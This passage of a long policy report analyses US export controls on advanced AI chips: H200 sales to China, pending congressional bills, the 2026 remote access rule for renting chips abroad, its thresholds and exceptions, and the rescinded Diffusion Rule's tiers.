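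Another argument for the sales is that revenue from China pays for American research. But $2.4 billion would have been about 4% even of Nvidia's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier, which was about $57 billion. If chips are scarce, the sales also add less revenue than they appear to, because Nvidia could have sold much of the same factory output to other customers.

Selling US chips to China might also slow Huawei's growth by taking away customers and the money it needs to improve its chips. That depends on whether Huawei is short of buyers or chips, and the 2026 evidence suggests the Chinese market is short of chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't pay that if they could get enough good local substitutes. James reports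 that Chinese chips are taking over the home market, but Beijing's import limits push companies toward them regardless of what Washington approves.

### Arguments for refusing

People who oppose sales also base their argument on China's chip shortage. China has skilled researchers, data and electricity, but US controls limit the chips it can buy and the machines it needs to make its own. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If computing power is China's main constraint, each H200 sold there directly eases it.

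Even the small deliveries matter by this standard. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H200. Ten thousand H200s could supply that in 12 days. (The figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run, and newer models need more.)

The Hong Kong stockpile would matter far more if it is as large as reported. Beijing would be leaving more computing power in storage than Huawei planned to produce in 2026 with the 910C, its best-known AI chip. In 2025, Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and each has a lower peak speed than an H200.

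Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in is a problem for the case against selling them, since a government that thought computing power was its most urgent need would presumably admit them. But Beijing may be accepting slower progress now in return for a stronger chip industry later, and its decision to allow H200s for training suggests that it knows where Chinese chips fall short. Another problem is that after four years of controls, Chinese companies still release models only months behind the best American ones. More chips might have closed that gap, though nobody can test this. The shortage may also limit how many people a company can serve more than it limits the quality of the best models.

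On the evidence so far, the case against selling China the H200 is stronger than the case for it. The shortage is real, and the benefits supporters promise depend on a scale of sales that Beijing won't allow. But refusing to sell has less effect while Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) want Congress to act on this, arguing that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes that China can exploit.

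### Bills in Congress

The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks has championed, would limit the president's control over AI chip sales to China. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, it would give Congress 30 days to block a license.

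BIS already presumes that it will deny license applications for Blackwell chips such as the B200. But it can change that policy as quickly as it did for the H200, whereas ending a statutory ban early would normally take another act of Congress. The bill would still leave H200 sales possible, subject to the 30-day window.

The GAIN AI Act, which failed in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to get it out of the annual defense bill. The H200 rule's supply conditions now do something similar, but only for chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

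This time, congressional leaders have added the AI Overwatch Act to the defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. In July, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the package needed.

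Negotiators released the combined text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on December 8. Techkoll reports that it includes all three acts, none of which was then law, and that the House Rules Committee was due to consider it on December 9, before final votes in both chambers.

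## Renting AI chips in data centers abroad

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. Since November 19, 2026, the remote access rule has required a license for most large rentals of this kind, but only if the chips are outside the United States. The legal status of some earlier deals is in dispute.

### Why renting was legal

The EAR regulate goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip over a network receives none of these. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how the regulations apply) concluding that selling computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly concluded that a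 company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting it, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

Renting chips abroad mattered less when most cloud customers used ordinary processors to run websites and business software. For training an AI model, renting chips is nearly as good as owning them. A company can rent 2,000 chips for two months, download the finished model and keep it after the lease ends.

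Before November 2026, the headquarters test applied to Chinese companies that acquired chips, not to those that rented them. ByteDance needed a license to put its own H200s in a Malaysian data center, but a Malaysian operator could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance. BIS warned in May 2025 that some rentals might require a license, but only if the companies involved knew that the customer's model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

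Chinese companies used this freedom heavily. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. Southeast Asia meets about two-thirds of this overseas demand, so it may supply around 15% of China's computing power.

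### Who needs a license

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. Suppose an American server maker is about to ship 2,000 H200s to a data center in Finland and knows that the operator will rent them to Tencent. The server maker needs a license before it ships them. If the operator instead buys the chips for European customers and rents them to Tencent a year later, the server maker has done nothing wrong, but the operator needs a license because it has changed the use of the chips.

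The Bureau of Industry and Security places this duty on the data center's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster points out that the duty applies even to those who took no part in the original sale. A company that buys used chips, or takes over a data center full of them, therefore has to check what its Chinese customers are renting.

American cloud companies also need licenses to serve these customers from data centers abroad. The same BIS rule introduced a separate license requirement for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States from that requirement. The exemption doesn't apply to section 744.24, so an American company still needs a license to rent Alibaba several thousand H200s at a data center in Singapore.

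A customer counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The control therefore covers ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore but not a German carmaker's office in Shanghai.

A Chinese startup might try to get around the test by moving its headquarters to Singapore. BIS expects data center operators to check for direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries, which should expose moves that exist only on paper. But Chinese ownership alone does not trigger the control, so a company that has really moved and has no parent in China seems to fall outside it.

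Section 744.24 covers the chips in 3A090.a and .b, the computers in 4A090 that contain them, the related .z items, and associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately or chips that fall below the 3A090 thresholds, such as the H20.

### How many chips a customer can rent

The control applies when a data center provides restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' TPPs. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so up to 757 of them fall under the limit. An operator that rents out whole servers of eight chips could provide up to 94 servers without a license.

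| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Each chip in a GB200 rack has a TPP of about 40,000, or 2.88 million per rack. Four racks total 11.52 million, just under the limit, and a fifth exceeds it. The newer GB300 racks do 4-bit arithmetic faster, which raises the TPP to about 60,000 per chip, so a third rack exceeds the limit.

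These quantities are small by industry standards. A cluster of 757 H200s draws about one megawatt, while companies now build AI data centers that draw hundreds. Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which together have a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold seems to limit how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it can use them. A company could presumably rent 757 H200s all year.

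### Linked data centers and indirect access

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator that provides Alibaba with 500 H200s at each of ten linked sites provides 5,000 in total, more than six times the limit.

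The boundary of a linked group is harder to define. Cloud companies routinely connect their sites and copy data between them so that a failure at one doesn't interrupt service. On a broad reading, a company's entire worldwide network could count as one data center. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

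It is also unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to different customers. BIS describes the control in one place as covering computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H200s in the same building, none is near the limit, but together they exceed it. Counting them together is safer for the operator. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for companies to raise in their comments to BIS.

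The rule also covers "indirect" access, most clearly through a reseller, as when a Malaysian operator rents chips to a Singapore firm that rents them to a company in Shenzhen. It also covers computing power provided "for" a restricted company, which presumably includes a contractor that trains a model for a Chinese client and hands over the weights.

Many ordinary services give indirect access to computing power in some sense. When a Chinese retailer pays a foreign company for answers from a chatbot, the answers are computed on data center chips that the retailer doesn't control and can't use to train anything. A very broad reading would require every company that sells AI services to measure how much computing power each Chinese customer uses. BIS says it aims to stop restricted companies from training or running advanced models. That gives some support to a broad reading, because the retailer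 is causing someone else to run one. BIS could help by addressing this case in its response to comments.

Resellers also make the knowledge requirement more important. An operator several contracts away from the final customer may not know who it is. But if the operator avoids asking, BIS can treat that as knowledge.

The rule also has no de minimis allowance for chips that a company knows are going to a covered data center. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because the chips stay subject to US export controls even after a foreign manufacturer builds them into another product.

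### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. BIS exempted these systems because it judged that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception is valuable to ByteDance, whose short-video apps depend on recommendations, and to online retailers such as Alibaba.

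It may also be the easiest part of the rule to abuse. The same H200s can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, and an operator that rents out whole servers often can't see what its customer is running. The operator could ask for written assurances, which are the cheapest option but also the weakest. It could also monitor power use and network traffic for signs of large training runs, or insist on running the recommender itself.

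The technical distinction is also less clear than it used to be, because some companies now build recommenders with the same type of neural network used in chatbots and train them in much the same way. BIS could reasonably decide whether a system qualifies based on what it does rather than how it works, but a company might then train a general-purpose model and describe it as the basis of a better recommender.

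### How BIS will review applications

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, so it starts with no presumption when a local operator in Malaysia wants to rent H200s to ByteDance. Oddly, BIS presumes that it will deny the license if ByteDance wants to send its own H200s to the same building.

One possible reason for this is that ByteDance can move or sell chips it owns, whereas an independent operator can cut off a tenant that breaks the terms. But the tenant can train the same model in the meantime, so if the rule is meant to stop such training, there is little reason to treat rentals more leniently. BIS may simply have wanted to keep some discretion, which would also help in negotiations with Beijing.

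### Services that were already running

Many data centers were already renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. Under section 744.24(b)(3), these data centers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. After that, they "face future export restrictions".

Operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. A 1995 executive order generally gives the government up to 90 days to resolve a license application or refer it to the president, so an operator that took a few weeks to prepare its application could miss the deadline. The transition covers only data centers that were already providing the service, so an operator that had signed a Chinese tenant but hadn't switched on the chips probably needs a license before it starts.

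BIS's summary mentions the exception for recommender systems directly after this deadline, which suggests that existing recommender services don't need a license either.

"Future export restrictions" are an unusual penalty, probably chosen because of how the control works. If a data center keeps renting the same chips to the same customer, no chip moves and no use changes, so there may be no export, reexport or transfer for BIS to license. BIS would then have trouble fining the operator for missing a license, but it can stop the operator from getting more chips. BIS's summary of the rule mentions Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons involved in evasion.

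Most operators would take that threat seriously. An operator on the Entity List would struggle to get spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips, and its other customers might leave. A company that had built one data center for one Chinese tenant and didn't plan to expand would have less to lose.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule also makes claims about whether past deployments were legal when companies from D:5 countries or Macau had remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". This matters because the EAR forbid anyone to use, service, finance or resell an item they know was exported illegally. If the original shipment to a data center was unlawful, the data center's bank and repair contractor may also face liability, regardless of what happens with the license.

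BIS says the existing controls require a license to ship advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in restricted countries. Some deals would fit that description even without the new rule. If a small Malaysian firm bought chips only because a Chinese company had promised to rent all of them for their useful life, and the Chinese company chose the equipment and paid for it in advance, the Malaysian firm would look like a front for the real buyer.

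The argument is much weaker for an ordinary rental. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a cloud customer uses a chip without receiving it. BIS also told companies in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity was not subject to its rules. In Wiley's view, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing this access before the new rule. BIS itself describes section 744.24 as a new restriction, although also as "a logical extension of existing controls".

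Courts tend to side with companies that relied on an agency's earlier position. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of an old regulation, partly because companies would have faced large liabilities for conduct the department had long left alone. A data center operator could make a similar argument if BIS tried to punish it for a normal rental of chips in 2025. The operator would probably have to wait for BIS to bring a case, since Congress exempted export controls from the usual law on challenging agency decisions in court.

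### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules and consults other departments about them. But its press release announcing the remote access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House.

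BIS's statement attributes the rule to someone else. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was finishing the rule and that it might help the department answer its critics.

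The unusual authorship probably doesn't make the rule invalid, since Commerce issued it under its own powers, but the practical effects could be larger. BIS's staff will have to decide on applications and answer questions about terms like "linked data centers", and they may not know what the drafters meant. The Treasury's role also connects the rule to trade policy, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in trade talks with China in 2025. Companies planning investments around the rule have to consider that the administration might give up parts of it in negotiations.

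### Data centers inside the United States

A Chinese company can still rent chips in the United States without a license under section 744.24. The section applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of chips to a data center in Texas is none of these, even if the data center's customer logs in from Beijing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that it also isn't illegal for Chinese companies to build the data centers themselves and use the chips from abroad.

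Taken literally, the rules would let Tencent rent 10,000 Blackwell chips in Texas without an export license, but not 1,000 in Finland. In 2024, Reuters found from public tender documents that at least 11 Chinese entities had already sought restricted US technology or cloud services.

Allowing customers to rent chips in American data centers has some advantages. Chips are hard to smuggle out of a large data center while the operator is watching, and American authorities can demand records or order the operator to cut a customer off. The rent also goes to American companies. But the customer can still download the weights of a model it has trained, which is the outcome BIS gives as its reason for the controls abroad. Renting 10,000 chips in Texas would therefore seem to threaten national security if renting 1,000 in Finland does.

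American cloud companies have no general duty to tell the government about such customers. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers' identities and report foreign training runs of large AI models, but it left office without finishing the rule. On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This might encourage worried companies to report, but a company could still stay silent to keep a large customer.

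### Rentals below the threshold

Chinese companies can also stay under the limit. A company with 757 H200s would need about five months to supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek V3's final training run used. That is slow, and the most capable models of 2026 need far more computing power, but 757 chips are enough for a good deal of research and for training smaller models.

A company could rent 757 H200s from each of several independent operators. This works poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. It works much better for inference, since different sites can handle different users' requests without communicating. The main legal risk is that BIS might regard the sites as linked if the customer's own software balances work among them.

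A company that wants more than this can rent H20s, which are well suited to inference because they have fast memory. A data center with only H20s would have no items subject to section 744.24, so its operator could rent out any number of them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule's two main gaps, American data centers and chips already in place abroad, come from the Export Control Reform Act. The act lets BIS control the movement of an item or a change in its use or user, but doesn't mention access over a network. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS can control. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, regardless of where the chip was or how long it had been there.

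The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but Congress had not enacted it by December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation. It isn't one of the three chip bills in the annual defense bill.

The act would give BIS a power without requiring BIS to use it, so an administration could still keep American data centers open to Chinese customers. The act would make the law clearer for companies, since BIS would no longer have to describe a rental as a kind of shipment. But it would also let BIS regulate many more services than the current rule allows, and cloud companies would have to rely on BIS to use the power narrowly.

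### Early effects on cloud contracts

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators delayed or canceled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's findings. The figure includes delays as well as cancellations, so some of the business may return if BIS grants licenses or non-Chinese customers take the space.

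Nanos and colleagues also cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries in the rule. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some operators that rent to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their chips, and lenders have paused financing for such projects.

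Section 744.24 is one of several causes. The separate license requirement for those four countries applies even when an operator has no Chinese customers, and BIS gave shippers little time to adjust. Goods already in transit on November 19 need a new license unless they meet certain conditions and arrive by December 21. Nvidia is also under pressure in Washington over chips that reached China illegally, which gives it another reason to be cautious. Chip sales by operators with Chinese tenants are better evidence that the remote access control itself is having an effect.

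Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China through known owners or tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is more than 45%. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across the four countries would be 63%. These figures cover all data centers, not just those with AI chips, so they are a rough guide to how much business the rule puts at risk.

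Chinese-linked operators have the most to lose, because their main tenants now need licenses and they don't qualify for the exemption for American companies. The two biggest, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and much of their link to China is through ByteDance. American private equity firms own four of the ten and were already considering selling them, but will now find it harder to get a good price.

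Banks are exposed as well. Data centers in the region have borrowed $48 billion through syndicated loans (loans that several banks share) since 2023, and Southeast Asian banks provided 31% of that. Chinese banks provided only 12%, but that understates their risk because fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion toward a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia. The effects may reach beyond the region, since investors are already reviewing deals in Japan and the rule could cover ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

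### What Chinese companies can do instead

Chinese AI companies could train their models at home and run them abroad, a response that SemiAnalysis considers possible, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This makes technical sense because a company can divide the work of running models, called inference, among small sites more easily than training. But section 744.24 covers both inference and training, so running the models abroad would still require licenses, small separate rentals or less powerful chips.

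Training at home is also difficult. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100. Their designers also compete with makers of phones and cars for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The H200s in storage in Hong Kong would help more, but Beijing has been unwilling to let most of them in. The new rule makes that policy more damaging to China, because companies that used to make up the shortfall with data centers in Malaysia now have a harder time doing so.

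China can put pressure on the United States in return because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on talks before the US-China trade truce ends on January 10, 2027. That is more than five weeks before existing data centers need their licenses, so the two governments could still change the terms before most operators have to cut off any customers.

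## Exporting AI chips to the rest of the world

Companies in most countries can buy H200s for their own use without a license. Malaysian companies could too until November 19, 2026, when the remote access rule added Malaysia and four other countries to the list of places for which a seller needs a license. The list is still much shorter than the one BIS planned in January 2025 under the Diffusion Rule, which would have covered the whole world.

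### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before it left office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while still making it available to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule.

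The rule required a license to send the most capable chips anywhere, even to Canada, but relaxed that requirement according to a country's tier. The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy as many chips as they wanted under a license exception. The third tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, and by default BIS would deny licenses to export there.

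All other countries were in the second tier, from India and Israel to Poland and Switzerland. Buyers there faced limits on computing power:

| Route for second-tier buyers | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed orders, per country through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Orders by a local company that BIS had vetted, through 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

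A government could double the allowance of 790 million TPP by signing a security agreement with Washington. But a fixed amount of TPP covers fewer chips as chips get faster, so the original 790 million would have covered only about 22,000 B200s.

Under the rule, American cloud companies that BIS had vetted could build data centers abroad without a license for each shipment, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 7% of it in any one second-tier country.

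### The control on model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. A country that can't buy enough chips to train one could therefore gain a lot from a copy of the weights. To prevent this, the Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091, the control list's first entry for model weights.

The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any publicly known model was thought to have used at the time. It left out published weights, because the EAR generally don't apply to published information. It also left out unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, so the control would have loosened whenever someone released a stronger open model.

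BIS dropped the rule before developers had to comply with this part of it, and the November 2026 rule removed 4E091, the entry written for model weights. An American developer that wants to store a closed model on a server in another country no longer has to consider that entry, although controls on military and weapons uses still apply.

### Objections to the rule

Chip and cloud companies criticized the rule as soon as it came out. Nvidia called it misguided, and Microsoft argued that customers in second-tier countries would lose confidence in their supply of American chips and turn to China. The European Commission also objected, because BIS had put ten EU members in the first tier and the other 17 in the second, although they share a single market.

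Some in the industry supported the rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to keep it and tighten the allowance for small orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase among many shell companies.

Microsoft's warning about China was more convincing as a long-term prediction than as a description of 2025, when Huawei couldn't make enough chips for China itself. The diplomatic objection was stronger, because the rule offered Poland and Switzerland a larger quota if they cooperated but no clear way into the first tier.

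On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also promised a replacement, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS had not fully worked out what this would look like.

### What the announcement left unclear

BIS's announcement that it was dropping the Diffusion Rule left unclear whether it would still apply the headquarters test for buyers to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The test dates from November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* says the Diffusion Rule had moved the test out of its original section, at least for the most capable items. A company could therefore argue that BIS had stopped enforcing the test along with the rest of the rule.

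BIS rejected that argument in guidance issued on May 31, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) concludes that the 2023 requirement had remained in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the pause in enforcement was narrower than some companies may have assumed.

The companies' argument was weak because the regulations had required a license the whole time, in one section or another. Still, BIS took more than a year to clarify whether ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary could buy the best American chips.

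When BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. The exception lets sellers send controlled chips to private companies that develop, produce or store such products, as long as the companies are not located or headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. It has become more useful now that Malaysia and Thailand are on the license list, because factories there assemble and test electronics for the rest of the world.

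### Where a seller needs a license now

Apart from the five new countries, the current license requirement covers largely the same countries as the one the Bureau of Industry and Security set in October 2023. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restores the license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:1 includes Vietnam and much of Central Asia, and D:4 includes most of the Middle East. The 2023 version exempted countries that also belonged to certain trusted groups, so a sale to Israel didn't need a license even though Israel is in D:4.

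Here is how the rules would treat an order of H200s, assuming that the buyer won't rent large amounts of computing power to restricted companies:

| Buyer | Location of the chips | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company | Germany | No | Germany isn't on the list |
| Indian company | India | No | India isn't on the list |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five added countries |
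| Microsoft | Malaysia | No, but reports are due | Microsoft is headquartered in the United States |
| Saudi company | Saudi Arabia | Yes | Saudi Arabia is in D:4 |
| Microsoft | United Arab Emirates | Yes | The UAE is in D:4, and the exemption for American companies covers only the five added countries |
| ByteDance | Germany or Malaysia | Yes | ByteDance is headquartered in China |

### The five added countries

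The Bureau of Industry and Security says it chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". US officials suspect that companies in Southeast Asia have passed large numbers of Nvidia chips to China. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. TikTok's 2025 announcement of a large data center in the state of Ceará may have drawn attention to the country, though that sounds more like a worry about remote access than about smuggling. Singapore is on the list even though it is in one of the trusted A groups.

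The exemption applies when the company that receives or uses the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips has to file reports, which are due monthly according to Stan. For example, a distributor that ships servers to Amazon in Malaysia has to report the shipment. The reports should give BIS a running record of how many chips American companies are placing in these countries.

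BIS's summary of the rule mentions no cap on the exemption. The Diffusion Rule would have stopped Amazon from putting more than 7% of its AI computing power in Malaysia, but Amazon now faces no such limit.

For small local buyers, the new rule looks stricter than the Diffusion Rule. A Thai university that wanted 100 H200s could have used the old rule's license exception for small orders. Morrison Foerster lists only one of the old rule's license exceptions as surviving, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, and it doesn't cover running the chips, so the university now seems to need a license.

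The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS doesn't have to take comments first, so this could happen quickly. Investors planning a data center in the Philippines, for example, have to allow for that possibility.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. A country whose status is lowered could also lose license exceptions for goods unrelated to AI. Import restrictions would need a different legal basis, such as the Section 232 powers that Trump used for the chip tariff. BIS doesn't explain in its summary what counts as tolerating evasion, so a government can't easily tell how much enforcement would be enough.

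### How governments and suppliers responded

Within hours, two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring with US officials how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reported the next day that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, had confirmed the talks. By November 18, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (CNA, 2026).

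Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and didn't want the country to become a hub for sending American chips to China. She promised closer scrutiny of data centers. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Malaysia began acting before the rule came out. On November 13, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether chips brought into the country had left again and, if so, whether legally. Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025.

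All of these statements were conciliatory. The four governments want American chips and the data center investment that comes with them, and a public fight over the rule would make a license harder to get. Singapore has the strongest negotiating position because it can offer help with investigations into companies based there. Its home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with Singapore's own inquiries.

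Suppliers were more cautious than governments, and several reportedly stopped deliveries to the region. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, stressed at an event in Singapore on November 17 that the rule was still interim. Digital Realty rents space to customers who often install their own machines. In those cases, whether a seller needs a license probably depends on where the customer is headquartered rather than where Digital Realty is.

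### Does the exemption favor American cloud companies?

Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. A Singapore bank that wants 200 H200s to detect fraud needs a license to buy them, but it can rent the same chips from Amazon the same day. Even if BIS approves the bank's application, the delay gives Amazon an advantage.

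There is a security argument for treating companies differently based on where they are headquartered. US authorities can demand records from an American company and prosecute its executives at home, and a large cloud company would be risking its whole business to profit from a few thousand smuggled chips. But headquarters are only a rough guide to risk. Super Micro, an American server maker, is under scrutiny in both the US and Singapore over chip sales, and many local buyers in Singapore have no connection to China.

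Local businesses can still earn money from the exempt companies by leasing them land and buildings and selling them power. But this is a smaller and less profitable role than running a cloud service, and it leaves Malaysia or Thailand dependent on a few American firms for advanced computing. The critics are right about the effect of the exemption. If BIS is worried about diversion, it would make more sense to base the exemption on how well an operator controls its chips than on the operator's nationality.

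The requirement may also make American technology harder to promote. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes how Southeast Asian governments must choose whether to build on American or Chinese technology while also preventing illegal diversion. A government that chooses American chips now knows that BIS can impose a license requirement three days after announcing it.

### The program to promote American AI

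In the press release announcing the new restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security also repeated the government's commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. The main instrument is Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It required the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program within 90 days.

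Under the order, groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions. A package has to include:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security measures for the models
- applications for specific uses, such as health care or farming

The companies also have to explain who will build, own and operate the data centers and what federal support they want. Commerce chooses among the proposals in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the president's science adviser. The proposals it selects become "priority AI export packages" and get priority for government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The State Department coordinates this support and the related diplomacy.

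Commerce opened the program in October 2025 by asking companies how it should work, including what should count as a full package. This is difficult to define because many customers want to choose each part separately. A government might want Nvidia chips but prefer a locally trained model or a free one, and a seller that requires it to take the whole package could lose to one that doesn't. But a poorer country with few engineers may prefer a system that works on delivery, especially if it comes with cheap American loans.

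The order requires every package to comply with the export controls, so even a package with priority status may need an export license. For a package going to Indonesia, the seller now needs a license if an Indonesian company receives the chips, but only has to arrange for the monthly reports if Microsoft receives them.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have the money and energy for very large data centers. Because they are in Country Group D:4, sellers need a license to send them advanced chips, which has let the US government bargain over the terms of sales. During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

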